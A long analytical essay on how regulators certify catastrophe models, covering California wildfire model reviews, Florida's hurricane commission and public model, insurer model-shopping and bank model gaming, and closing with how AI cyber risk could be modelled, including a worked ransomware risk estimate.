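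Money is another difficulty for consumer groups. California pays groups that make a substantial contribution to rate cases, and Consumer Watchdog received $643,530 in 2024, all of that year's awards, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Los Angeles wildfires intensify political jousting over home insurance premiums*. But for model reviews, a group can request payment only after the commissioner has resolved a rate application that relies on the resulting determination. The group may have to hire a wildfire scientist for months of meetings without knowing whether any insurer will use the model in a rate filing.

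The California Department of Insurance's notice for Karen Clark & Company's model (2025) shows how little the public may participate in a review. Voss admitted two organisations, but both withdrew, and the ten meetings took place with the vendor alone. The department gave no reasons for the withdrawals, but uncertain pay may have contributed.

### The bargain in late 2026

In one example of the reform's results, Farmers Insurance (2026) announced in May 2026 the approval of a new rating plan that used parts of Lara's strategy. The plan raises rates by an average of 1.5% statewide, and the company expects it to add several thousand policies in distressed areas over two years.

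The California FAIR Plan, the insurer of last resort, had 677,000 residential policies by November 2026, more than double its 2022 total. Five thousand new policies would equal less than 1% of that. *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (Sumagaysay, 2026) reported an analysis that found few new policies in high-risk areas despite the incentives. It is early to judge, since the first models passed only in mid-2025 and insurers then had to prepare filings and wait for approval. *Jane Kim declares victory in commissioner race* (CalMatters, 2026) reported that the new rules were starting to show signs of working.

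Jane Kim, a former San Francisco supervisor, won the November 2026 election to succeed Lara, who could not run again. She has criticised the price increases that followed his rules, and Jergler (2026) reported in *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* that she intends to review those rules. The determinations for the three models extend well into her term, but a commissioner who distrusted models could still examine each rate filing more strictly or start rewriting the regulation.

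### What the NAIC does

The NAIC cannot approve a model for use in premiums, because each state regulates its own market. Its Center of Excellence for catastrophe models stays neutral, but trains regulators and helps them get access to vendors' documents and tools. The NAIC's primer is also only advisory and takes no position on whether catastrophe models are sound. It includes questions for regulators to ask after a preliminary assessment of a model, and summarises the specific rules of only six states: California, Florida, Hawaii, Louisiana, Maryland and South Carolina.

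This costs little and helps a small state question a vendor more effectively than it could alone. But fifty departments may each examine the same model, or each assume that another has done so. Vendors present one state's approval as a recommendation to others. When Verisk's wildfire model passed review in California, the company pointed out that Nevada had already approved it.

Models have a more formal role in the NAIC's capital formula. An insurer reports its 1-in-100-year losses from hurricanes and earthquakes after reinsurance, and the formula combines them as if the two were independent:

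Catastrophe charge = √(hurricane loss² + earthquake loss²)

An insurer with a hurricane loss of $300 million and an earthquake loss of $100 million has a capital charge of $316 million, which then goes into a larger formula with the insurer's other risks. The NAIC at first collected modelled wildfire losses only for information, without a capital charge.

The insurer may use one or more of several listed commercial models, or its own model if its home regulator agrees. It must attest that it used the same data and assumptions as in its internal management of catastrophe risk, a requirement that resembles the European use test on a smaller scale. An insurer that reported one model's low figure to the regulator while relying on another's high figure to buy reinsurance would be signing a false statement.

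Insurers now buy many other models and data sets from outside companies, including AI systems that help to set prices or select customers. State regulators have authority over the insurer but often little over the vendor. The NAIC's 2023 bulletin on AI says that insurers should check the AI systems they buy and seek contract terms that let them audit the vendor. In 2024 the NAIC created a task force to design a framework for overseeing third-party data and models, including AI. One idea under discussion in 2025 was to have vendors register with state regulators, who could then question them directly.

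Through registration, regulators would learn which companies supply the market and whom to call when something goes wrong, but registration would not by itself test the companies' products. A reviewer of a hurricane model can examine a defined output, such as the loss cost for a house in Miami. A general framework has to cover roof photographs, credit data and a chatbot that handles applications, so it is likely to examine how vendors govern and document their products and do little to check whether any particular result is right.

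### Florida's public hurricane model

Florida addressed the secrecy problem by paying for a model that the state could inspect freely. The state funds Florida International University through its Office of Insurance Regulation, and the university leads the researchers from several institutions who built the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model. Private insurers can also use the model.

The Florida Statutes' *Public hurricane loss projection model; reporting of data by insurers* requires home insurers to hand over their claims and details of the property they cover within 30 days of a written request. This gives the university a considerable advantage over commercial modellers, which depend on insurers willing to share their data. The university can request data from every home insurer in the state, including those that had unusually bad losses and may be reluctant to share them.

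Insurers can use the model in rate filings for a fee that covers reasonable operating costs, and the law lets them see all its assumptions, factors and detailed results. The law doesn't mention householders. The regulator uses the model free of charge to review filings. Citizens, the state-backed insurer, must consider the model when setting its windstorm rates.

The public model has to pass review by the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, like any other model. The commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) records a three-day visit in May 2025 to examine version 8.3. The commissioners had found four deficiencies in the submission, all involving missing or incomplete answers, and the university had corrected them on time.

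The report also contains signs of a tight budget, or at least of slow updating. The university had not used any damage observations from after 2004 to validate its estimates for building interiors and utilities, although Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian had struck since. It took repair costs from a 2008 price guide, and its vulnerability functions for personal homes had not changed since the 2017 standards. Most of the new staff whose résumés the team reviewed were students. The right to demand claims data is of limited use without enough staff to analyse the data.

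One assumption, which is public and so open to challenge, had a visible effect on prices. The model treats a roof more than 25 years old as having been replaced, so a house can become cheaper to insure by ageing past that threshold. The statewide loss cost fell by 3.5% as more houses qualified for this kind of treatment. New hurricane data raised it by 4.2%, and all the updates together raised it by 0.8%.

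### Does the public model keep private ones honest?

Suppose an insurer files for a rate using a private model that gives an average loss cost of $5.00 per $1,000, and the public model gives $3.80 for the same houses. The regulator can ask the insurer to explain the difference. If it comes from a few ZIP codes or one type of roof, the regulator can ask about those specifically, and the insurer may discover that it entered the data incorrectly. Without a model of its own, the regulator would have to rely on the vendor's explanation or on published tables that don't match the insurer's customers.

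The comparison can't show which model is right, though. Both have passed the same review, and Florida law requires insurers to use an accepted model without adjustment, so the regulator can't reject $5.00 just because the public model's figure is lower. Agreement between the two would also be weak evidence about extreme storms. As a check, the public model is probably most useful for catching misuse and for letting the regulator learn how such models work.

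The model's influence is hard to measure. The law that created it doesn't require the regulator to publish how often a comparison led to a lower rate or a corrected filing. The model's continued acceptance shows that a university group can meet the same standards as commercial vendors, but not that the vendors behave differently because of it.

### Plans for a public wildfire model

California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to develop a public wildfire model and publish it on the insurance department's website. According to Insurify's *California Set to Launch First Public Wildfire Model for Home Insurance*, the bill also called for the department to make recommendations on future funding by September 1, 2026. Publishing the model would go further than Florida's law, which gives access to insurers, and would meet much of Consumer Watchdog's demand for a copy to test.

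Kim's plans could expand the use of such a model. She proposes to move wildfire cover into a mandatory public programme, with premiums based partly on each home's wildfire risk and partly on the cost of rebuilding it. Private insurers would still sell the rest of a home policy. Ding (2026), in *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance*, put the proposed fund at $3 billion to $6 billion, part of which would help homeowners make their houses more fire-resistant. The plan needs support from the legislature and the governor. The Los Angeles Times' *The new state insurance commissioner has a plan* (2026) reported doubts among insurers and consumer advocates about its start-up funding and claims handling.

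If the plan succeeded, private wildfire models would lose much of their role in California's home premiums, but the state would still need to estimate each home's risk. It would then set prices with a model instead of judging the prices that companies set. California's current reviewer works for the insurance commissioner, and might have to examine a model that the commissioner's own programme depended on. Florida has a separate panel to review models, although two of its members run state bodies that use hurricane models.

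## Does certification make models more accurate?

Certification has made hurricane models better documented and has probably removed some mistakes from them. There is much less evidence that it brings their estimates closer to the losses insurers later pay. One reason is that Florida law requires models to be "accurate or reliable" without defining either word, and the definitions the reviewers supplied do not require a model to match the facts.

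### What the two words mean

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology calls a model accurate if it meets the Commission's standards, which are meant to ensure scientifically acceptable projections. The Commission adds that accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model "conforms exactly to known facts", because that would contradict the nature of modelling. It defines a reliable model as one that consistently gives statistically similar results on repeated use, "without inherent or known bias".

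The first definition is partly reasonable, because nobody knows the true 1-in-100-year loss and a reviewer can't require a model to match it. But the definition is circular, because calling an accepted model accurate only means that the commissioners accepted it. The two accepted models that differed more than threefold on the 1-in-100-year loss in 2000 were both officially accurate, although at least one must have been badly wrong.

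The definition of reliability is mainly about consistency. A model that always returns a loss cost of $5.00 per $1,000 for a house whose true loss cost is $3.80 is perfectly consistent, and its bias is not "known" if nobody knows about the gap. The word "inherent" might cover this bias, but reviewers can act only on a bias they can find.

The statute refers to methods with "the potential for improving" loss projections, which the Commission takes to mean improving on the methods insurers used before 1995. Those methods were mostly averages of past claims, so a model could meet this standard and still be very inaccurate. The Commission's general finding is that an accepted model produces accurate and reliable results for the whole state "given the data and scientific research currently available".

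### What the reviews have improved

The clearest benefit of certification is the information it produces about models. In *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty* (2011), the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter described its frustration at trying to get modellers to quantify the uncertainty in their own results. It knew of only one public case in which they had done so, for the Florida Commission. The firm welcomed those figures because they helped users put the results in context, though it thought the methods for measuring uncertainty were still at an early stage.

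The Florida Commission publishes the tables that modellers file, which has also helped researchers. Erik Heitfield, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, used them to compare seven competing models ZIP code by ZIP code. In *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (2026), he calls Florida's process probably the most detailed and rigorous in the country.

It is harder to say how many errors the reviews catch. The Professional Team's public reports record its concerns, but a concern can be anything from a missing answer to a wrong number. Counting the corrections that changed a loss estimate, and measuring the size of each change, would provide better evidence than general statements about rigour.

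Reviews were also supposed to reduce disputes over rates, and for about a decade they may have helped. The sociologist Ian Gray interviewed 27 people in and around the industry for *Hazardous simulations* (2021) and found that the models had created a consensus after Hurricane Andrew. Consumer advocates helped persuade regulators to adopt them, because a price based on a long record should not jump the day after a storm. The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers $80 billion without a repeat of the 1992 insolvencies. Higher premiums, stricter building codes and more reinsurance all contributed, so the models were only part of the reason, and the reviews helped only indirectly.

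The consensus did not last. Weinkle's doctoral thesis on Florida's hurricane insurance, *The Prediction Racket* (2013), concluded that conflict over the science in the models contributed to a growing belief that the state's hurricane risk was uninsurable.

Almost every coastal insurance department follows Florida's decisions, according to Gray, and a former commissioner wrote on the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog that most states simply accept the models Florida has approved. This saves them a lot of work, but a mistake the Florida reviewers miss can affect premiums from Texas to the Carolinas.

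The effect of certification is hard to separate from everything else that has changed since 1996. Computers have become faster, and insurers have paid hundreds of thousands of claims that modellers could learn from. There is also no obvious comparison group, because insurers in Florida can use only accepted models in their rate filings, so any modeller who wants their business has to apply.

### A hundred acceptances

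The table counts the hurricane models that the Florida Commission has accepted under each set of standards. It uses the companies' current names.

| Standards | Models accepted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 | Verisk |
| 1997 | 3 | Cotality and Moody's joined |
| 1998 | 5 | E.W. Blanch and Tillinghast–Towers Perrin joined |
| 1999–2000 | 5 | Applied Research Associates joined, Tillinghast left |
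| 2001–2005 | 4 | E.W. Blanch left |
| 2006–2015 | 5 | Florida's public model joined |
| 2017 | 6 | Karen Clark & Company joined |
| 2019–2021 | 7 | Impact Forecasting joined |
| 2023 | 6 | Applied Research Associates left |

These add up to exactly 100 acceptances over 21 sets of standards, and Verisk's model was accepted every time. Intelligent Insurer's *Florida okays all six bidders in hurricane model review* (2025) reported that all six modellers who applied in the latest round succeeded.

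The commissioners can reject a model or accept it subject to modification. It is not clear whether they have ever rejected one, because the published record lists only acceptances. Moody's, then called Risk Management Solutions (RMS), withdrew a version of its model from review in 2007 after several unfavourable presentations. The list does not show this withdrawal, and Moody's appears under every set of standards since 1997. A rejection followed by a successful appeal would not show either. The verbatim transcripts of the Commission's public meetings should settle the question, since every vote takes place in public. The list also does not explain why three modellers dropped out.

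The list of accepted flood models also doesn't show why a company is absent. The Florida Commission accepts flood models from only three organisations, and Moody's, Verisk and Cotality are not among them. They may have failed, withdrawn or never applied.

A strict review can still have a high pass rate, because modellers have to declare that they are ready, can correct faults during the process, and can wait for the next round if they expect to fail. Most of the filtering should therefore happen before the vote. But a high pass rate limits what an outsider can learn from a pass. Suppose half of all submitted models are sound and reviewers accept every sound one. If they also accept 90% of the unsound ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is sound from 50% to only 53%. If they accept 30% of the unsound ones, it rises to 77%. A review that accepts every model can improve models only by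 making their owners fix them.

### Accepted models and later storms

The most direct way to measure accuracy would be to run each model on an actual hurricane, using the version insurers had before the storm, and compare the losses it predicts with the claims. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for Hurricane Ian in 2022, an obvious candidate.

The Florida Commission's standard on known losses now includes Hurricane Ian, but it applies to the next version of a model, whose makers have already seen Ian's claims. A better test would run the versions accepted before Ian with the storm's actual track and winds. Most of the materials for this exist. The Commission has the specifications of every accepted version, the Catastrophe Fund has data on insured property, and Citizens has its claims. The test would show how well each version estimated damage, but not whether it correctly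 estimated how often such storms occur.

The 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons offer a partial comparison. Gray, citing a later Guy Carpenter review, reports that the models missed roughly 30–60% of losses in some of the coastal counties the storms hit, largely because insurers had supplied poor data about the houses. The models also underestimated how much the cost of builders and materials rises when several storms strike neighbouring areas. The Florida Commission reviews the models but not each insurer's records, so it can do little about the poor data.

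A good match between predicted and actual losses would also need a point of comparison. *Catastrophe Models*, an early critique, proposed a public benchmark made from past losses, adjusted for the growth in buildings and wealth since they occurred. In forecasting terms, a model would have skill only if it predicted losses better than the benchmark did. The insurer Travelers had adjusted its own catastrophe losses this way for years, so the idea was practical. Florida's standards include a comparison with the historical average, but no test of whether the model outperforms a simpler method.

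### The five-year forecasts of 2006

The biggest test of the review system came after the storms of 2004 and 2005. Reinsurers paid about a third of insured losses in 2004, roughly what they expected in a severe year, but two-thirds in 2005. Munich Re, the largest reinsurer, said the models needed adjusting. In response, RMS changed its main estimate from the long-term average to a forecast of hurricane activity over the next five years. The account that follows draws mainly on Gray.

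RMS had two scientific reasons for the change. Researchers at the National Hurricane Center had argued in 2001 that Atlantic hurricane activity rises and falls over decades, and that the active period at the time might last another 10 to 40 years. In 2005 the climate scientist Kerry Emanuel argued that warming seas were making storms more destructive. If either was right, an average that gave full weight to the quiet decades from the 1970s to the 1990s would be too low.

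To produce its forecast, RMS first took its simulated storms from the active years between 1930 and 1960 instead of the whole record. It then asked a small group of climate experts to weight 13 factors that affect hurricanes, such as El Niño and changes in wind with height. The experts revised their weights over several rounds until they agreed, and RMS fed the result into the simulation. This way of polling experts is a version of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s for questions with little data, including which American cities the Soviet Union would bomb.

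The first RMS forecast, for 2006 to 2010, raised estimated hurricane risk by 21–40% in the Atlantic and Gulf states. Within a year, RMS's two main competitors, AIR (now Verisk) and EQECAT (now part of Cotality), had produced similar versions. Rating agencies applied the RMS forecast and concluded that insurers in the southern Atlantic states, mainly Florida, were $82 billion short of what they needed.

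Two national consumer groups asked regulators to reject RMS's new model. They accused RMS of colluding with insurers to raise premiums and said the industry was breaking its promise to base prices on the very long term. RMS replied that premiums were too low for the true risk, that taxpayers would pay the difference, and that people would not strengthen their houses if premiums understated the risk.

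RMS submitted the forecast to the Florida Commission in the summer of 2006. A specialist who reviewed it for the Commission told reporters that the company could not satisfactorily answer some questions, especially about its reliance on a small group of experts. RMS withdrew the forecast in 2007, so the commissioners apparently never voted on it.

Other modellers avoided the problem by submitting only their long-term versions. When the Commission recertified EQECAT's model, the company was also offering clients a "near-term" view based on years when the Atlantic was warm, but Claims Journal noted that the certification did not cover it. Scientists at AIR concluded that their near-term approach depended on too many uncertain steps to justify using it to set rates, since even a warmer Atlantic does not necessarily mean more hurricanes reaching land. In 2007 they replaced it with a supplementary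 set of storms for warm years.

Some states went further than Florida. In 2014, South Carolina's insurance department prohibited insurers from using "short-term", "near-term", "medium-term" or "warm-water" model versions in their rates, and any other version with a similar effect under a different name.

### Were the reviewers right?

No major hurricane made landfall in the United States between 2006 and 2010, which made the forecasts look badly wrong. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, compared their skill to that of a room full of monkeys. He had served as an expert for one of RMS's later forecasts.

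The quiet years were fairly weak evidence against a higher hurricane rate. If major hurricanes reach the US coast about 0.6 times a year, roughly the long-term average, the chance of none in five years is about 5%. If the true rate were 30% higher, the chance would be about 2%. The quiet years were therefore about two and a half times as likely under the long-term average, but unlikely under either rate.

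Pielke argued more generally in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (2009) that with so many different forecasts on offer, some would beat the historical average by luck, and it would take decades to distinguish that luck from skill. A rough calculation supports him. The US coast has averaged about 1.8 hurricane landfalls a year. A forecast of 30% more would mean about 12 landfalls in five years instead of 9, but chance alone moves the total by about 3 in either direction. A test at the usual 5% threshold would need about 40 years of landfalls to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and by then the company would have replaced the forecast many times.

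In a 2010 summary of that work, Pielke advised using the long-term record as the baseline and openly identifying any departure from it, so that people could tell evidence from judgement. In *82 Billion Prediction* (2010), he urged RMS to abandon the forecasts altogether. Besides the weak science, he saw an apparent conflict of interest, because some of RMS's clients benefited when the company put the risk above the historical average.

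The reviewers' scepticism was justified on the evidence available in 2007, because the company was asking householders to pay more based on a forecast that nobody could check. But the long-term average may still have been wrong. State officials had reason to prefer the lower figure, because voters dislike premium increases. A panel that insists on the historical record will also be slow to recognise a real change in the climate.

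The forecasts still affected premiums indirectly after the decision. Reinsurers and investors can use a model without Florida's approval, and insurers pass on the cost of reinsurance, which can make up as much as a third of a coastal premium. If a forecast raised that cost by 30%, the premium would rise by up to 10%, even though the insurer's own filing used only the long-term version.

### Climate in today's accepted models

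The 2025 standards are more flexible than the outcome in 2007 might suggest. Modellers may adjust the historical storms for a changed climate if they also report the unadjusted frequencies. This is close to what Pielke recommended, because readers can see the baseline and how far the modeller has moved from it.

Accepted models already contained judgements of this kind. Heitfield, who studied the models accepted under the 2019 and 2021 standards, found that all of them started from the same federal record of storms, but some gave less weight to older data because their makers considered it less representative of today's climate. Discounting the 1920s is a milder version of simulating only the storms of 1930 to 1960. Modellers now make this choice inside a long-term model, without an explicit five-year forecast.

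Even with near-term forecasts excluded, modelled hurricane losses per Florida property rose by 50% between 2006 and 2023, according to Collier in *Pricing Climate Risk*. Costlier repairs and better claims data may account for some of this, so the increase isn't a measure of climate change.

### "Truthiness" and the replies to it

In *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models*, Weinkle and Pielke (2017) argued that accuracy is the wrong thing to expect. Calls for premiums that reflect the "true" risk assume that science can measure the risk accurately and that the measurement should dictate the price, and they questioned both assumptions. Using examples from Florida's rate-making, they argued that many conflicting theories are compatible with the evidence, so modellers have to choose among them, and do so partly according to the outcomes they prefer. On this argument, a model includes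 a political position on which risks society ought to manage.

Weinkle had described the practical consequence more bluntly in her thesis, which Pielke supervised. She wrote that if nobody can judge the scientific quality of the models, they serve in rate-making simply as political tools, and each side supports the model that gives the rate it wants.

The first half of the argument, that modellers must choose, is well supported. Heitfield concluded that the accepted models differed mainly because of their makers' assumptions and judgements, since the makers all had substantially the same data. The claim that preferences about outcomes guide those choices is harder to establish. Two honest engineers can disagree about how much damage a 120 mph wind will do to a roof without caring what happens to premiums. The five-year forecasts fit the claim better, because reinsurers were pressing for higher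 estimates and RMS supplied them, although RMS could also cite published science.

In *Insurers' computer models deeply flawed*, the journalist St. John also pointed out that outside scrutiny came from a single public body, which was sworn to keep most of what it saw secret. Critics therefore can't check whether the commissioners' confidence is justified.

Modellers and commissioners have answered critics mostly by vouching for the process. On the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog, the former commissioner recalled being consistently impressed by the panel's knowledge and competence, and an AIR spokesman told PropertyCasualty360 that certification gave users more confidence in the company's models. Neither addressed whether the models' estimates are right. The Florida Commission gives a better reply in its definition of accuracy, because it concedes much of the critics' case. If accuracy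 means meeting agreed standards, a certificate does not measure the true risk.

Weinkle and Pielke's criticism is also limited, because some models are plainly worse than others even if none can be called true. A model that predicts higher losses for a stronger house is wrong whatever one's political views, and the review can detect that error.

### Capture

The Florida Commission has some protection against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The state pays for all the Commission's activities, so it doesn't depend on fees from modellers. The rules also forbid commissioners and modelling organisations to contact each other directly about the Commission's work, except when a commissioner joins an on-site visit.

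Other rules favour people with technical staff. Anyone who wants to change a standard must submit the exact wording of the amendment and state the problem it would solve at least ten business days before the meeting. The chair can refuse to hear topics outside the Commission's remit. A modelling company can easily meet these conditions, but a group of householders who only suspect that something is wrong would struggle to. The Commission has also adopted a principle that its reviews should not restrict competition or thwart innovation among modellers, but it has no similar principle about premiums.

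The dispute over RMS's near-term forecast is the best evidence that modellers did not control the panel. RMS was one of the largest vendors, and insurers, reinsurers and rating agencies all had reasons to want the forecast approved, but the panel did not approve it. The dispute is weaker evidence that the panel was independent of the state, because the state's politicians also wanted the forecast rejected, and the trustees who appoint the panel's chair and approve its budget are elected officials.

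### Convergence

Another concern is that certification makes models more alike, because modellers copy whatever passed last time. If they copied the same mistake, one storm could cause losses that every insurer had underestimated.

The models accepted in Florida still produce different loss estimates. In Heitfield's comparison of the seven models accepted in 2021, losses fell steeply from south to north in some models and changed more gradually in others. The models also gave different estimates of how much safer inland areas were.

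The models are more alike in structure. The Commission has reviewed only computer simulations, on the grounds that no other approach is widely accepted. It is hard to tell whether certification caused this similarity, since the first modellers had settled on the design before 1995. But a company with a quite different method would face standards, forms and six groups of questions that were all written for the usual one.

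### Gaming by the choice of model

Disagreement among accepted models creates an opportunity for insurers, who can file with whichever one supports the premium they want. Heitfield analysed this as a simple pricing rule, in which the regulator caps the premium at a fair markup over the loss estimate the insurer submits:

Maximum premium = (1 + markup) × submitted loss estimate

With a markup of 25%, a model that estimates losses of $3.80 per $1,000 allows a premium of $4.75, and one that estimates $5.00 allows $6.25. An insurer constrained by the cap will choose the model with the highest estimate, even if it believes another is more accurate, and no one has to falsify anything. This incentive would disappear if the regulator based the cap on its own model. Heitfield thinks Florida's regulator combines the two approaches, using the public model as its own check.

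He then looked for the effect in premiums from 560 Florida ZIP codes, home to 76% of the state's population, in 2019 and 2021. Premiums were higher where the models disagreed more, after he accounted for expected losses, house prices and income. He estimated that if the disagreement had been 10% smaller in 2021, a typical homeowner would have paid $50 to $90 less a year. He couldn't tell gaming from caution with these data, because an insurer that is unsure of the risk may also charge more.

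*Model Risk in Physical Risk Models* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, examined flood, hurricane wind and wildfire models and found little association between premiums and disagreement among models. This result and Heitfield's could both be true, because Heitfield studied one hazard in a state where insurers must use accepted models. Florida's 2023 law that lets insurers average several models probably does little to prevent cherry-picking, because they can still use only the model with the highest estimate.

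### Lessons from approved bank models

Banks provide better evidence on gaming, because borrowers default often enough for researchers to check the models. Under international rules, a bank with its supervisor's approval can use its own estimates of credit risk to calculate how much capital it must hold. Lower estimates reduce that requirement, as they do for European insurers that use internal models.

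*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines individual loans in Germany, where banks introduced the model-based approach at different times. It compares loans under the new rules with loans not yet under them, which helps to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of economy-wide changes.

In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' approved models underpredicted the share of borrowers who defaulted by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A bank that expected 100 defaults among 10,000 loans would have had 150 to 200. They also found that default and loss rates were higher for loans the banks had made under the model-based approach.

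The published study found that the underreporting was larger at banks that had more to gain from it, a pattern that honest mistakes would not explain. Large banks also benefited at the expense of smaller ones. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues concluded that overall credit risk had increased, contrary to the purpose of the reform, and that simpler and more transparent rules would work better than further refinements.

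The comparison with Florida is imperfect. A German bank built the model that set its own capital, whereas a Florida insurer buys one from a company with many customers and may not alter it. Insurers filing for a rate also gain from a high estimate, while banks gain from a low one. European insurers are a closer parallel because they adjust vendors' models and use the results to set their own capital. They could have similar incentives to underestimate risk, but a supervisor would have less chance of detecting it. In the example above, 150 defaults instead of 100 is about five times the usual chance variation if borrowers default independently. Recessions make defaults cluster, so the excess is weaker evidence of bias in practice, but a few years of loans can still expose a biased model. An insurer that halved its estimated frequency of the worst hurricanes could go undetected for a century.

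## What would there be to certify in AI risk?

The Florida Commission certifies only catastrophe models, but a certifier of AI risk assessments would first have to choose among three kinds of object. A hazard proxy is a test task whose result people take as evidence of whether an AI system could contribute to serious harm. A threshold is the capability level at which a developer has promised to act, for example by adding safeguards. An AI risk model is an explicit chain of steps from an AI capability to a harm, with an estimated probability or size for each step. Of the three, only the risk model is meant to do what a catastrophe model does, and developers rely on it least.

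### Test tasks

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that an AI model had carried out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director, told Computer Weekly that the attack ran from reconnaissance to full control of the network. The simulated network is a proxy for the real hazard, and a certifier could check how realistic it was and whether the model had outside help. The test does not measure how often real criminals would try such an attack.

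Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, is a simpler proxy. Anthropic has included Cybench results in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) puts the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 20% and that of the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55–60%. A certifier could confirm that a developer ran the puzzles properly, but that would not show that a model that scores 60% can break into a company.

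### Thresholds

Thresholds connect test results to decisions. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, so it applied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3.

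Two testers could disagree about how much help is "significant". The risk itself is also hard to measure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes risk thresholds for rare and very harmful events as hard to set because reliable risk estimates are lacking. It presumes that this is why uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who do not, are most common for these weapons.

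A threshold can also be based on the size of the harm. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, compares attacks that would cause $100 billion of damage with attacks that would cause $10 billion. GovAI thinks the smaller attack may be the more useful threshold. The most capable states may already be able to carry out the larger one, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside a war, so it is unclear how much an AI system would add to that risk. This kind of threshold specifies the harm more precisely than Anthropic's, but someone still has to work out whether a particular AI system makes a $10 billion attack feasible.

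That requires an account of how an attack would unfold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write down the assumptions behind such an account, including the tools and skills an attack requires, the kinds of attacker, and which software flaws are in scope. A certifier could require developers to state these assumptions, much as European supervisors require insurers to identify when an assumption would be false.

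Murray and colleagues think tests and thresholds are not enough. A developer that adds safeguards when a test score crosses a threshold has not measured the risk before or after, so it can't tell how much the safeguards reduced the risk or whether they are sufficient. Murray and colleagues propose modeling the risk itself. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, takes a similar approach, using test results to inform the steps of a probability model, with phishing as a case study.

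### A ransomware model, number by number

Murray and colleagues, a team led by the research organisation SaferAI, built nine models of cyberattacks, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies four numbers:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

They published full workings for one scenario, in which criminal groups of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. A group gets in through a flaw in a web application, copies the firm's data and encrypts its systems. It then demands a ransom to restore the systems and keep the data private. The baseline version assumes that AI gives the criminals no useful help.

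| Factor | Best estimate | 5–95% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1–40 | Police and industry reports, plus assumptions |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75–500 | Three rough calculations |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | A separate range for each step | Surveys of firms' defences, plus judgement |
| Ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000–400,000 | Industry surveys |
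| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000–1.5 million | Industry surveys |

The figure of ten groups comes from a series of assumptions. The modellers started from LockBit, a ransomware brand that had about 190 affiliates (the criminals who carry out the attacks) at its peak. They assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three largest brands and 50 for each of five others, which makes 700. They assumed that about a third of these, rounded to 200, were groups of the right size, and that 40% of those attacked firms of the right size, which leaves 80. They then assumed that 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine, which they rounded up to ten.

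The share that both steal and encrypt data is especially uncertain. Other sources the modellers consulted found data theft in 83–96% of ransomware cases, though some of those criminals may not have encrypted anything. If the model used 90% instead of 40%, it would have about 21 groups, and its expected harm would double.

The modellers estimated the number of attempts a year in three ways. Dividing a group's working time by the effort per attack gave about 150. Dividing past successes by a success rate of about 10% gave 350, and a guess at how many payouts a gang needs to stay motivated gave 400. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the first method.

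The second method's result depends on whether an affiliate is one person or a whole group. LockBit had about three victims per affiliate per year, so a group of ten would have about 30 successes a year if each member is an affiliate, but only about three if the whole group counts as one, as it does elsewhere in the model. The baseline implies about 13 successes a year.

For an attack to succeed, the group must complete nine steps, including getting in (60%), running its own code (50%), gaining administrator rights (70%) and encrypting the systems (80%). Each probability assumes that the previous step worked, and multiplying all nine gives a 6.4% chance of success. Hardly any data exist on failed attacks, since criminals rarely publicise them and many victims keep quiet, so most of these probabilities are judgements that one cybersecurity expert then reviewed. The ranges are wide enough that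 raising the chance of running code to 90%, the top of its range, would increase the expected harm by 80%.

The ransom figure is based on the assumption that 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. Multiplying all the factors together gives an expected harm of about $102 million a year.

To check the result, the modellers compared it with the $813 million in ransoms that the data company Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2024. In the model, each criminal brings in about $210,000 of ransom a year. At that rate, the roughly 3,000 people the modellers assume to be in the business would collect roughly $600 million, which is reasonably close. However, this total would be the same for any number of groups, so the comparison provides no support for the figure of ten. It also doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up 80% of the loss.

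### How AI enters the model

The modellers next estimated how each factor would change if criminals had unrestricted access to AI. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench and another five from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for an AI system to find, exploit or repair. They then asked cybersecurity experts what each factor would be if an AI system could solve a given task. For example, an expert might estimate how many groups would be active if AI could exploit a certain flaw.

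Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence for up to 50 combinations of factor and task. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and gave a second set. Their probability estimates were fairly similar, but they disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the disagreement grew as the tasks became harder.

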